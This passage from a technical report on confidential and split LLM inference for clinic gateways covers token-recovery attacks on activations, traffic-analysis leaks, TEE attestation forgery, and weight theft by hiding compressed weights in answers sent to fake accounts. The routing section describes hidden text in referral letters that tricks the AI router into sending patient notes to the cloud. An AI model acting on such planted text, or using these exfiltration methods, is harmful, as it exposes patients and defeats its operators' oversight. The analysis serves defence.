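These figures don't contradict ActInv's, because Fan and Wang's server can calculate exactly what any guess would produce, while Cunningham's attacker has seen the equivalent of a page or two of text. Cunningham describes the results as a lower bound, since the network processed each token separately and a better attacker could use the surrounding words.

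Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025), in *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, show how much more an attacker can recover with more examples. Their malicious server also lacks the weights of the layers it doesn't host, but it can send its own text through the system and record the activations that arrive. They found that each list of activations depends far more on its own token than on earlier ones, so lists for the same token form clusters. A classifier trained on text similar to the victim's recovered over 90% of tokens at every depth they tested. Another version, with very few queries and no sample text, still recovered more than half the tokens from early layers.

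The attack may not work that well everywhere. It scored only 43% when Fan and Wang reran it on Qwen3-8B, perhaps because it had less training data or less suitable text. Still, relying on the server having few examples would be unwise, because if every clinic request starts with the same standard instructions, for instance, the cloud company can match that known text to the activations it receives.

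Cunningham calls it a "critical assumption" that the cloud doesn't have the local weights. With a public model, the user has to fine-tune the local layers and keep the result private. If the cloud company supplied those layers, this would be hard for the clinic company, which would have to change them without spoiling the answers from the rest of the model.

Suppose it managed this and put the same private layers on all 200 gateways. Someone with one stolen gateway could copy these layers and pass them to an insider at the cloud company. The insider could then use ActInv on requests from every clinic, including past requests if the server had kept their activations. Replacing the layers would protect future requests but not activations already saved. Giving each gateway its own version would limit the damage to one clinic, but would require training and testing 200 versions.

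### What the defences cost

Adding random noise to the activations is the simplest defence, but it works poorly. Fan and Wang tried it on the smallest Qwen3 model and had GPT-4o grade the answers from 0 to 4. With noise of 0.1, the attack still recovered 87% of tokens from general questions, and the answers scored 2.64. Raising the noise to 1 cut recovery to 3%, but the answers then scored 0.54 and were useless.

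The trouble is that random noise mostly points in directions that don't mislead a reconstruction. PriPert, Fan and Wang's own defence, calculates which changes would throw the attacker off most. In its main version, it sets some of the activations to zero, choosing them for their effect on the reconstruction instead of simply dropping the smallest. The results below are for the 30-billion-weight model on medical questions:

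| Activations set to zero | Tokens recovered, smallest dropped | Answer score | Tokens recovered, PriPert | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 2.57 | 90% | 3.26 |
| 50% | 97% | 1.81 | 44% | 2.58 |
| 90% | 45% | 1.32 | 16% | 1.99 |

PriPert is clearly better than dropping the smallest numbers. But at the 50% setting, which Fan and Wang favour, the server still gets 44% of the tokens, and the answers are noticeably worse than at 10%. A drop in accuracy that is tolerable in a general chatbot might be dangerous in a clinic. Medical questions are also harder to protect than general ones because rare medical terms have distinctive embeddings, so the words the server gets may well be the ones a patient would most want to hide.

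ActInv compares activations by their direction, which still counts whatever values the attacker's guess produces in the zeroed positions, so Fan and Wang aren't quite right that it already ignores the zeros. An attack that compared only the surviving values could do better. PriPert takes about 4.4 seconds per 1,000 tokens on the same kind of gaming card, while random noise takes about one second. PriPert would add less than half a second to a typical medical question, though a gateway with weaker hardware would need longer.

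Keeping more layers on the device slows generation only slightly. In Cunningham's system, each extra layer adds about 3 milliseconds per token, and a token takes about 120 milliseconds, most of it spent on the network. The extra layers have to go at both ends of the model, because the server also has access to activations close to the finished answer. Going from two local layers to eight at each end would add 12 layers, or about 36 milliseconds per token. This would be worth doing if the server lacks the local weights, but Dong and colleagues' results from the middle of a model suggest that it would add little protection if the server has them.

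The split itself slows inference. The same local machine could run all of Mistral 7B at about 39 tokens a second, compared with about 8 when it had to wait for the cloud on every token. Split inference makes sense only when the model is too large to run locally.

Li and colleagues limit how much of a conversation the cloud may use. A server normally caches intermediate results for earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them. In their design, each request includes settings for whether the server may use this cache and how many earlier entries it may look at. This control has almost no effect on speed, since removing it changed the time per token from 96 to 97 milliseconds.

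However, the cloud still stores the whole cache. An honest server will follow the limit, but the limit doesn't stop a curious administrator from copying the entries. The device also sends each token of the answer back to the cloud for checking, so the cloud can read the reply. A reply that explains how to take a particular HIV drug reveals much of the question. Li and colleagues list what the cloud can see but did not test a reconstruction attack. The limit would be stronger if the server deleted old entries, though the device would need some way to confirm that it had.

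With all these defences, the server still computes on readable activations. The alternative is to let it decrypt the data only inside a TEE.

### What an observer on the network learns

Someone on the clinic's wireless network can't read the encrypted activations or text, but can see the size of each message. Most websites and AI services use encryption that adds a fixed amount to a message's length. Chatbots usually stream their answers one token at a time, so the packet sizes reveal the lengths of the words.

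In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) used these sizes and the time between packets to work out what people were asking about. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, sent each to a model 100 times, and mixed them with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers to recognise the money-laundering conversations from the encrypted traffic alone, and tested them on wordings held back from training.

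They did this with 28 models from major providers. The score measures how well a classifier finds the target conversations without raising false alarms, and a perfect classifier gets 100%. For 17 models, the best classifier scored at least 97%. Amazon's and Google's models leaked less, with scores between 71% and 84%. Google's models sent many tokens at a time, which probably helped reduce the leakage.

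The most alarming figure is an extrapolation, as McDonald and Bar Or acknowledge. They estimate that if one conversation in 10,000 were about the target topic, an observer could find 5% to 20% of those conversations on 17 models with no false alarms. But they had fewer than 12,000 unrelated questions, including those used for training, which is too few to rule out rare mistakes. If the classifier found 20% of the targets and wrongly flagged just one unrelated conversation in 10,000, it would raise five false alarms for every correct one. Real traffic is also messier, although an observer who watched the same person for weeks would have more than one conversation to analyze.

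The test suggests that someone observing the clinics' traffic could probably learn to spot a chosen topic among unrelated ones. Telling one diagnosis from another would be harder if all the traffic was medical, and McDonald and Bar Or didn't test that case.

They tried three defences on GPT-4o mini, a model that proved hard to protect:

| Defence | Score without it | Score with it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
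| Add random-length padding to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% | A little more data |
| Send five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
| Insert fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Grouping tokens worked much better on most of the other models McDonald and Bar Or tried. They think padding probably makes the attack impractical with current methods, even though a score of 92.9% is still high.

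The researchers warned providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft added random padding. By November, some other providers had declined to act and several had not replied. The published scores predate the fixes, so they don't measure how those services behave now.

Without waiting for the provider to act, a customer could have the gateway request the complete answer in one piece. This would hide the individual tokens but still show roughly how long the answer was. The clinician would have to wait for the whole answer before reading any of it.

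Split inference changes this leak without removing it. In the basic version of Cunningham's system, every token's activations take up the same 8 kilobytes, so packet sizes no longer reveal word lengths, but they do reveal how many tokens the question had. A faster version guesses several tokens ahead and checks them together. The guesses are right more often for computer code than for creative writing, so an observer might be able to tell from the pace of the traffic what kind of text the model is producing.

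### Which requests leave the device

The attacks on prompts and packets begin after a request has left the device. An attacker who can influence which requests leave may not need any of those attacks. In the clinics' original setup, the gateway's software acts as a router, choosing which cases go to the cloud. It judges how hard a case is by reading the text, some of which may come from outsiders.

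Suppose a referral letter contains hidden text designed to make a simple case look difficult. If the router evaluates the whole case, it could send the patient's notes to the cloud along with the letter. This would help an attacker who can read data at the cloud company but can't get into the clinic. The same text could also increase the clinic company's bill. Text that makes a hard case look easy would instead give the clinician an answer from the weaker model, and the clinician might not notice.

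How well this works depends on the router. A router that looks only at request length is easy to predict, and anyone can change the length by adding text to a letter. A trained classifier is harder to predict, but an attacker with a stolen gateway could test thousands of phrases on it without anyone noticing. A phrase that fooled that gateway would also fool the identical ones in all 200 clinics.

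A router that sorts by confidentiality has a similar weakness if it relies on a model to recognise confidential text. Unusual spelling or a foreign language might get a patient's name past it. Routing data by its source is safer. The gateway could refuse to send anything from the patient-record system unless a clinician approved it, however the router classified the text. This would block some useful requests, and clinicians who see too many approval messages may start approving them without reading them.

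An outside observer can also see when the gateway contacts the cloud, and so which consultations led the router to send a request. If the gateway handles confidential cases locally, a lack of traffic during an appointment could hint that the case is confidential. The gateway could hide the pattern by sending dummy requests at regular intervals, but the clinic company would have to pay for each one.

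## Can the cloud model stay encrypted while it runs?

Confidential computing can keep the cloud company's weights encrypted in storage, in the server's main memory and on the links between its chips, but the weights must be decrypted before the circuits can multiply with them. The security of a running model therefore depends on who can access the decrypted weights.

### From storage to the GPU

The cloud company encrypts the weights file with a random data key. It then encrypts, or "wraps", the data key with a wrapping key, which stays in a guarded key service. The company can store the wrapped data key next to the encrypted file, because a thief who takes both still needs the wrapping key.

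Wrapping saves a lot of work because the company can change the wrapping key by re-encrypting only the data key. A 256-bit data key takes up 32 bytes, while a model with 1.8 trillion 16-bit weights takes up 3.6 terabytes. If someone has already copied the data key, the company has to encrypt the whole file again with a new data key, and the thief can still read any copy of the old file.

To load the model, the company starts a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that the host's software never gets. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes a procedure in which both the processor and the GPU must pass attestation before the virtual machine receives the model's decryption key. This normally happens once, at startup, so it doesn't slow down individual requests.

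Software inside the virtual machine decrypts the weights and sends them to the GPU. NVIDIA publishes few details of this transfer, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs it for the H100 GPU, partly from intercepted messages between the drivers and the chip. The driver and a control processor on the GPU agree on a master secret, from which they derive session keys. The virtual machine encrypts the weights again with a session key and places them in a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the GPU can reach. The host can also read this buffer, but it contains only ciphertext. The GPU then decrypts the weights into a protected region of its own memory.

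Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe a more direct method that encrypts the link itself and needs no bounce buffer. The processor, the GPU and any switch between them must all support it.

| Place | Plain weights? | Who could read them |
|---|---|---|
| The company's training and packaging systems | Yes | Its own staff, or malware on those systems |
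| Storage | No | Someone who also gets the data key |
| The processor, inside the confidential virtual machine | Yes | Any program with enough rights in that machine, including a compromised serving program |
| The server's main memory | No | Nobody directly, but patterns in the ciphertext can leak secrets |
| The link between processor and GPU | No | Someone who also gets the session key |
| The GPU's memory | Yes, at least on the H100 | Code running on the GPU for that virtual machine, or someone who can probe inside the chip package |
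| Links between GPUs | Yes on the H100, no on the newer Blackwell GPUs | On the H100, someone who can tap the link, unless the traffic takes an encrypted detour through the host |

Sources disagree about whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their memory. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues say in *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) that the B100 does, though they had no B100 to test. Jain, Go and Mahajan say in *CloakLM* (2026) that both generations control access to this memory but don't encrypt it. NVIDIA says in its release notes that the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell encrypts traffic to its external memory chips, but this may not apply to data-centre GPUs, whose memory is inside the chip package. Gu and colleagues treat probing inside the package as out of scope because it is difficult and likely to destroy the chip. A cautious model owner should assume that weights in data-centre GPU memory are unencrypted.

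### What the protection costs in speed

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) has the most detailed measurements for Blackwell. They ran each workload with protection on and off on one server with Intel processors and eight B200 GPUs, using the same disks and model files. "Patched" in the table means they had modified SGLang, a program for serving language models, to suit confidential mode.

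| Model and software | GPUs | Workload | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, standard SGLang | 1 | 16 to 64 requests at once | 34% to 39% fewer tokens per second |
| Qwen2.5-72B, patched SGLang | 1 | 1,024 tokens in, 256 out, up to 32 requests at once | Under 1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, patched SGLang | 1 | Ten combinations of input and output length, 32 requests at once | Median 1.2%, worst case 6.5% |
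| MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion weights, patched SGLang | 4 | 1,024 tokens in, 2,048 out, 32 requests at once | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, patched SGLang | 8 | The same | About 3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, patched SGLang | 8 | 1,024 tokens in, 256 out, 32 requests at once | 14% |
| Training a 41-billion-weight model with 16-bit numbers | 8 | | 13% more time per step |
| The same training with 8-bit numbers | 8 | | 24% more time per step |

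Encryption hardly affects the GPU's calculations, and most of the slowdown on a single GPU comes from sending it instructions. Each instruction the processor submits takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode, and a language model may need many of them for every token. With Qwen3.5-9B handling eight requests at once, one step of generation took 4.51 milliseconds normally and 6.79 in confidential mode. The processor submitted about 185 instructions per step, which at 12 microseconds each accounts for 2.2 of the 2.3 extra milliseconds.

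Software can avoid most of this slowdown by recording a sequence of instructions and submitting them together. In a synthetic test, this reduced the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times. In confidential mode, standard SGLang also makes the GPU wait while the processor collects each new token. The patch moves that job to a separate thread.

When several GPUs share a model, they also have to encrypt the data they send each other. They exchange the most data while reading the prompt, so the added delay is a larger share of the total time when the answer is short. This matters to the clinics, whose staff may submit a long patient record and want a two-line answer. In one test with 256-token answers, MiniMax-M2.7 lost 9% of its speed with 4,000-token prompts and 14.5% with 32,000-token prompts. Qwen3.5-397B, which was divided among the GPUs in a way that needs less communication, lost 11% with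 the shorter prompts and only 2% with the longer ones. The cloud company can therefore reduce this slowdown considerably, but probably can't eliminate it.

NVIDIA's tests on its B300 GPUs gave similar results. The performance loss ranged from 1.0% to 7.5%, and only two of the 14 settings reached the 98% of normal performance that NVIDIA promises in its headline. NVIDIA sells the chips, and Asad and Grunseid work at the company Confidential.ai, so independent tests would be useful. Asad and Grunseid left out the time needed for attestation and for starting the virtual machine. In one of their tests, copying data to the GPU was about 15 times slower, which lengthens loading but matters little once the weights are in place.

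### Calculating without decrypting

Homomorphic encryption would remove the need for plain data on the server. A toy version uses a secret number, say 101. To encrypt 3, the owner adds a random multiple of 101, for example $3 + 7 \times 101 = 710$. To encrypt 4, the owner uses another multiple, $4 + 5 \times 101 = 509$. A server that doesn't know the secret can still multiply the two:

$$710 \times 509 = 361{,}390$$

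The owner divides the result by 101 and gets a remainder of 12, which is $3 \times 4$.

This toy scheme is easy to break. To prevent this, real schemes add a small random error to each ciphertext, which grows with every multiplication. In a calculation as long as a language model's, the server has to repeatedly run a slow procedure to shrink the error before it makes the answer unreadable. The ciphertexts are also much larger than the numbers they encrypt, and the server has to approximate any function that it can't build from additions and multiplications.

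In the usual design, the user encrypts the prompt and the server keeps the model's weights unencrypted. This would hide a patient's notes from the cloud company, but it wouldn't hide the weights from the company's administrators. The company could encrypt the weights as well, but the model would run even more slowly.

Secure multi-party computation splits each secret among several servers. If a weight is 7, one server might get 12 and the other −5, and neither number alone reveals the weight. To multiply it by an input of 3, the servers separately calculate 36 and −15, which add up to 21. If the input is secret too, each server holds only part of it, and the servers have to exchange masked messages to multiply. The scheme fails if the two servers pool their shares, so separate organisations should run them.

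The exchanges take time even if the calculations are fast. Suppose a model has 40 layers, each layer needs 20 exchanges, and a round trip between the organisations takes 10 milliseconds. The servers would spend 8 seconds per token waiting, or nearly 27 minutes for a 200-token answer. Putting the servers in the same building would cut the delay, but then one operator might be able to access both.

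When a clinician is waiting for an answer from a large cloud model, both methods are a poor substitute for confidential computing, which often adds only a few percent of overhead. But neither method relies on a chip maker's hardware to keep the operator out, and researchers have repeatedly bypassed that hardware's protections.

### Matching ciphertexts in memory

Encrypting the server's main memory hides the values stored there, but it doesn't hide when a value repeats. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, explains that current server processors encrypt data using a key and the data's physical address. If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the ciphertext is the same both times unless the key has changed.

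In the toy example below, a program writes the digits of a secret code to one address. The observer has already seen the program write a known 0 and a known 1 there.

| Write to address 500 | Value | Ciphertext with repeatable encryption | Ciphertext if the encryption changed with every write |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 (known) | 7A | 7A |
| Second | 1 (known) | C3 | 19 |
| Third | Secret | C3 | E4 |
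| Fourth | Secret | 7A | 52 |
| Fifth | Secret | C3 | B8 |

With repeatable encryption, the observer can read the code as 1, 0, 1 without knowing the encryption key. The observer learns nothing from the last column.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues exploited this weakness on servers with DDR5, the current type of server memory. They fitted an Intel server with an interposer, a small board that can observe or alter what passes between a processor and its memory. When a program signs a message, it may use pieces of its secret key to look up numbers in a table. The researchers matched the ciphertexts of those numbers to the table's entries to learn those pieces. They needed only one signature to recover an Intel attestation key.

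Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand equipment. Besides physical access, they needed control of the host's operating system to steer the right data through the part of memory they were watching and to control when the protected program ran.

The results differed between manufacturers:

- **Intel.** The researchers extracted a key that vouches for a machine's attestation reports, from a server that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. They could then sign convincing reports for software with no protection at all.
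- **AMD.** They extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine on a recent Zen 5 processor, despite a feature that hides ciphertexts from a malicious host. This result is narrower, because the keys belonged to the program and not to AMD's attestation system.
- **NVIDIA.** They didn't break into the GPU. With a forged Intel report, they passed off a GPU attestation from another computer as their own, and NVIDIA's check accepted workloads that were running unprotected.

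Two related attacks worked on older DDR4 memory. Intel (2025) describes WireTap, which also builds a dictionary of ciphertexts, and Battering RAM, which makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory so that an attacker can read and write protected data. Intel says an integrity-checking mode on some newer processors gives extra protection against Battering RAM. Intel doesn't offer that mode as a remedy for WireTap, and checking whether data has changed wouldn't stop an observer from recognising it.

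Some attacks on attestation don't need an interposer. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) demonstrates a software-only attack on AMD's older EPYC Milan processors that extracts the secret the chip uses to derive its attestation key.

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation because SEV-SNP isn't meant to prevent physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research doesn't change its position that such attacks are out of scope. Both companies had said so before, but some services used these chips precisely so that their users wouldn't have to trust whoever ran the machine.

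A quick fix is unlikely. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has said that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. Intel's earlier technology for personal computers varied the encryption with every write, but it protected at most 512 megabytes. Server chips had to cover up to a terabyte, so Intel gave up that variation.

### The same chips in a customer's building

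The TEE.fail attack requires physical access to the machine and control of its operating system. A dishonest administrator may already have both if the machine is in a customer's building rather than a guarded data centre.

Suppose the cloud company installs a server with its larger model at the clinics' headquarters. A member of the clinics' IT staff extracts the server's attestation key and uses it to pass off an ordinary computer as a confidential virtual machine. The cloud company's key service receives a valid report and releases the data key, which lets the employee decrypt the whole model. The equipment for this attack costs less than $1,000, while the model may have cost many millions to train.

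The attack takes expertise, and most customers don't want to steal from a supplier. A contract, tamper-evident seals and surprise inspections would add some risk for the thief. But on processors with this weakness, the cloud company shouldn't count on encryption to protect its weights from a determined customer. It could install a smaller model that it could tolerate losing, or keep the large one in its own data centre. The patients' notes are less of a concern here, because the clinic company already has them.

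### Checking that the machine is in a safe place

An attestation report describes what software a machine is running, but not where the machine is. After TEE.fail, some services began to check the location as well. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) links the virtual machine's report to one from a Trusted Platform Module, a security component that records how a computer started. The cloud provider has certified this module. The check fails if the two reports come from different machines, so an attacker can't combine a genuine certificate from a data centre with a report from a server at home.

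Sakurai's TEE Anchor is simpler. The organisation that runs the machine signs a certificate containing the processor's unique identifier, and a remote party compares that identifier with the one in the attestation report. An attacker can't get around this check with a stolen attestation key, because the chip maker has tied that key to the processor it came from. In tests, the comparison added about 5 milliseconds, whereas Rezabek and colleagues' method needs a report that takes 300 to 550 milliseconds to produce.

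Sakurai says that this lets a remote party confirm that a machine is in a secure environment. That slightly overstates it, because the certificate only shows that an organisation has vouched for the processor. If someone carries the server out of the building, the certificate still matches until the organisation revokes it. Rezabek and colleagues also have to trust the provider, and they argue that it would lose more in reputation than it could gain by attacking its own customers.

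A location check helps the clinics when they send patients' notes to the cloud, because it can exclude a machine in somebody's garage. It helps a cloud company much less when its model runs at the clinics' headquarters, because the processor there is on the approved list and the company is worried about the people in the building.

### Sharing a GPU with a stranger

A cloud provider can divide one GPU among several customers. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature gives each customer a separate partition, but *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) found that the partitions aren't fully separate on the GH200, a module that combines a processor and a GPU. Hardware counters track which data the GPU uses often, so that the system can move that data closer to the GPU. All the partitions share these counters and the driver that responds to them, so one customer's activity causes small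 delays for another.

A program without administrator rights could use these delays to tell which language model a neighbour was running, with an accuracy of around 90% or more. It could also estimate how many tokens the model had processed, with an average error of 4.6. The attack didn't recover any text or weights.

NVIDIA told the researchers that it doesn't consider this a security issue, because the leak reveals only coarse information and untrusted customers don't share the link between processor and GPU. The researchers reply that their attack doesn't require a shared link. For a clinic, the length of a prompt reveals little unless the observer already knows something about the patient. The cloud company can avoid this leak by giving a whole GPU to each virtual machine that handles patient data.

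### Scrambling the weights in GPU memory

CloakLM deals with a more serious case, in which someone reads the GPU's memory or taps the link to it from outside the serving software. Serving programs normally store each block of weights in one continuous stretch of memory, which makes a raw copy easy to interpret. CloakLM loads the layers in a random order and scatters the weights among 2-megabyte memory pages. The GPU has a map of where everything is, so the model still runs correctly. CloakLM also fills the link with meaningless traffic to slow down anyone copying data through it.

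Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM with models of 8, 14 and 30 billion weights. In the 8-billion-weight model, the share of memory ranges stored contiguously fell from 91% to 2%. Without CloakLM, the researchers could reassemble up to 11 gigabytes of a model from a memory dump in about eight hours, but with it they couldn't reassemble even 64 megabytes in that time. Because of the extra traffic, copying 48 gigabytes took more than 8 minutes instead of 45 seconds. Loading a model took about 1.1 seconds longer per gigabyte, but its answering speed didn't measurably change.

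The attacker in the memory test tried different orders of the pieces until the model gave a known correct answer. A better attacker might not need this trial and error if the model is a fine-tuned version of a public one. Each page still contains about a million plain 16-bit weights, which the attacker could try matching to the public weights. Zhou and colleagues used a similar comparison to undo disguises on devices. Jain and colleagues say they want to make theft harder and don't claim to make it impossible.

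CloakLM's protection also depends on the host and the serving software being trustworthy. A compromised serving program has the map, so scrambling the pages does nothing to stop it.

### An attacker inside the serving program

Confidential computing also does not protect the weights from an attacker who takes over the serving program through a flaw in its code. The attacker is then inside the confidential virtual machine, where the weights are in plaintext. Attestation may still pass, because the flawed program is the approved one. The attacker would then have to get the weights out of the data centre undetected.

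Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate how long that would take. They assume that the company inspects all outgoing traffic, so the attacker hides pieces of the model in ordinary-looking answers sent to fake customer accounts. The time in days is

$$T = \frac{M \times c}{E \times N \times s}$$

where $M$ is the size of the model in bits, $c$ is the fraction left after compression, $E$ is the number of bits each account receives per day, $N$ is the number of fake accounts and $s$ is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. For a model of 1.8 trillion 16-bit weights, they assume up to 200,000 accounts and a hidden share of up to one tenth. Those upper limits give these times:

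| What each account receives per day | Without compression | Compressed to 1/32 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The text, one image and 30 minutes of audio | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |

Brown and colleagues also assume a 0.1% chance per day that the company notices. For text alone, the attacker's chance of finishing undetected would rise from about 0.2% without compression to 83% with it. The real figures could be very different, because the assumed detection rate is a guess and doesn't increase when the attacker sends more data.

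A thief can compress a model much further than a company that has to run it, because the thief can recover the lost performance later with more training. Brown and colleagues reduced a 1.5-billion-weight model from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, then trained it on a billion tokens. It scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, compared with 56.5% for the original. They call this 16-fold compression, but going from 16 bits to 1.15 is about 14-fold.

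The evidence for compressing further is weaker. At 0.58 bits per weight, or about 28-fold compression, the score fell to 48.4%. The score of a model with 7 billion weights fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at 1.5 bits per weight, though it had much less repair training. The paper also suggests that 160-fold compression might work for a 70-billion-weight model, but this is based on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, and nobody tested the resulting model. The 32-fold compression in the table is therefore possible but unproven for a large model.

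Brown and colleagues tested three ways of changing the weights to prevent theft or help trace it. Training a model to resist compression made the compressed copy only 3% to 10% more costly. Regularly transforming the weights, so that pieces stolen at different times wouldn't fit together, looked more promising until the researchers found a way to convert the pieces to a standard form. A watermark recording the time and the server was easy to add and survived further training, but they didn't test whether someone could deliberately remove it.

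Limiting how much data leaves the server addresses the problem more directly, since halving the outgoing data doubles the time a thief needs. The cloud company could run the language model on machines that can send out only text, and generate images and speech elsewhere. Under the table's assumptions, a theft that would have taken a few hours would then take about six months, giving the company more time to find the intruder.

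## How do device and cloud prove themselves to each other?

A clinic gateway can't see whether the cloud machine receiving a patient's notes has memory encryption switched on. The cloud company can't be sure it is dealing with a real gateway, because any computer with a stolen password can pose as one. Attestation addresses both problems. RFC 9334, an Internet Engineering Task Force document on attestation, divides the work among three roles, which Google Cloud's documentation also uses. The attester is the machine that reports on itself, the verifier evaluates the report, and the relying party decides what to do with the result.

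### From challenge to key

Suppose the clinic company encrypts its fine-tuned model and keeps the key in a cloud key service. Each gateway has to prove itself at start-up before it gets the key. The gateway is the attester, an attestation service is the verifier, and the key service is the relying party.

1. The attestation service sends the gateway a challenge, a random number that it has never used before.
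2. The gateway creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. Its hardware then signs a report containing the fingerprint of the running software, the challenge and the temporary public key.
3. The attestation service checks the signature and the challenge, compares the fingerprint with its list of approved values, and signs a verdict.
4. The key service checks the verdict and encrypts the model key with the gateway's temporary public key, so that only this gateway can read it.

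In symbols, the report is

$$\mathrm{Sign}_k(m, n, p)$$

where $k$ is a private key that should never leave the chip, $m$ is the software's fingerprint, $n$ is the challenge and $p$ is the temporary public key.

Microsoft says that before the final step, the key service should check that a trusted authority issued the verdict, that nobody has altered or revoked it, that it has not expired, and that it satisfies the administrator's policy. AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* describes a simpler arrangement in which the customer writes the approved fingerprints directly into the access policy of the service that holds the keys.

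The gateway can use the same procedure to check the cloud before it sends a hard case. The cloud server is now the attester, and the gateway encrypts the patient's notes with the server's temporary public key. But the gateway should evaluate the report itself or use a verifier that the cloud company doesn't control. A root of trust can't itself be attested, as the documentation for Opaque Gateway points out, so somebody has to trust it without proof. If the cloud company's own service verified its servers, the clinic company would again have to take the cloud company's word.

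Without the challenge, the whole check can fail. WhatsApp's Private Processing system runs AI features such as message summaries inside TEEs in the cloud. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes how the system's reports originally contained no timestamp and no random value from the user's phone. An attacker who broke into one TEE once could have saved its report and connection keys, set up a fake server anywhere, and shown phones the same report indefinitely. Meta now includes a random number from each phone's connection in the report.

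The verifier also shouldn't trust every part of a report. WhatsApp's system read the firmware's security patch level from the report, but compromised old firmware could have falsified it. Meta changed the system to read the level from a certificate signed by AMD, which the firmware can't forge.

### Cloned, relayed and stolen gateways

| What the attacker does | Does attestation catch it? |
|---|---|
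| Copies a gateway's disk to another computer | Yes, if the signing key is locked in the original chip |
| Replays an old report | Yes, if every report must contain a fresh challenge |
| Passes the challenge to a genuine gateway and returns its report | Only if the report is tied to the connection |
| Extracts the signing key and uses it in another computer | No |
| Switches on a genuine stolen gateway | No, until the company cancels its identity |

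In a relay attack, the attacker's computer poses as a gateway and forwards the challenge to a real one, perhaps in another clinic. The report that comes back is genuine and fresh, so the attack would succeed if the key service sent the model key in a form the attacker's computer could read. To prevent this, the service encrypts the model key with the public key in the report, and the matching private key is inside the real gateway. The attacker would have to get the real gateway to sign a different public key, which approved software shouldn't do.

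A clone with the chip's own signing key is much harder to catch. Researchers glitched the chip in a Tesla Autopilot computer to extract the key that identifies the computer, and TEE.fail produced convincing reports for an unprotected server. The cloud company could look for one identity connecting from two places, or put a counter in each message and watch for numbers that repeat. Both methods work only if the genuine gateway is still in use.

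Apple wants to limit who uses its AI servers without learning who is asking. An iPhone first proves to an identity service that it is entitled to use the servers and receives a long-lived token. It exchanges that token for a batch of one-time tokens and uses one for each request. Apple signs the tokens blindly (without seeing what it signs), so its servers can recognise a valid token but can't connect it to the phone that asked for it.

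In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) tested these tokens by altering them on Macs. The service kept working when they replaced one Mac's tokens with another's. It even worked when they replaced only the long-lived token or only the one-time tokens, although Apple's documentation describes a check that the two belong together. They could also use a "one-time" token two to five times before it stopped working.

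Someone with copied tokens can use the service from the wrong device but can't see anyone else's requests. The greater privacy risk is that someone who controlled the server processing the requests could tell which ones came from the same device, because each one-time token comes with an extra value that links it to the long-lived token. Apple limits this risk by giving the values needed to make this link only to that server.

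The clinic company has no reason to keep its gateways anonymous, so it can give each one a named key in its chip, keep a list of which key belongs in which building, and remove a key from the list when a gateway goes missing.

### Why the model file needs its own check

The approved list may cover the software that reads the model file but not the file itself, so the company also needs to check the model's provenance.

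| What the company checks | What slips through |
|---|---|
| Only the running gateway | An approved gateway loads a model with a backdoor |
| Only the model's origin | The genuine model runs on a gateway whose altered software copies out the weights and the notes |
| Both | A flaw in approved software, or a harmful document from an approved source |

A signature on the model file shows only who signed it and that the file hasn't changed since. If an intruder altered the model on the company's training server before signing, the company would sign the altered version. Microsoft therefore requires the build system to attest too. The training server reports what it was running when it produced the model, and the verifier follows the chain of attestations back to hardware it accepts.

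In Microsoft's design, updates to documents and agent instructions also come through the trusted build system, so a change made at a clinic shows up as a mismatch. Provenance can confirm that a drug list came from the expected publisher, but not that the doses in it are right.

### Attesting what a model is like

A regulator might want to know more than where the clinic model came from, for instance which data the company trained it on or how it scored on a safety test. The company can't hand over the training data because it includes patients' notes. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check claims about a model's training data or test scores without revealing the data or the model.

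PAL\*M runs an operation such as fine-tuning or evaluation inside a confidential virtual machine with a protected GPU. It takes fingerprints of the inputs, the operation and the outputs, and the hardware signs these fingerprints along with its attestation. A regulator can check this evidence later, using reference values from an authority it trusts, without contacting the machine that ran the operation.

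Large training sets make this difficult. They don't fit in protected memory, so the program reads records from ordinary storage in random order, and someone could change a record before the program reads it. An ordinary fingerprint would also come out differently for each order. PAL\*M instead gives each record its own fingerprint and combines them in a way that ignores the order. In a toy version with three records whose fingerprints are 17, 5 and 42, the combined value is their sum:

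$$17 + 5 + 42 = 42 + 17 + 5 = 64$$

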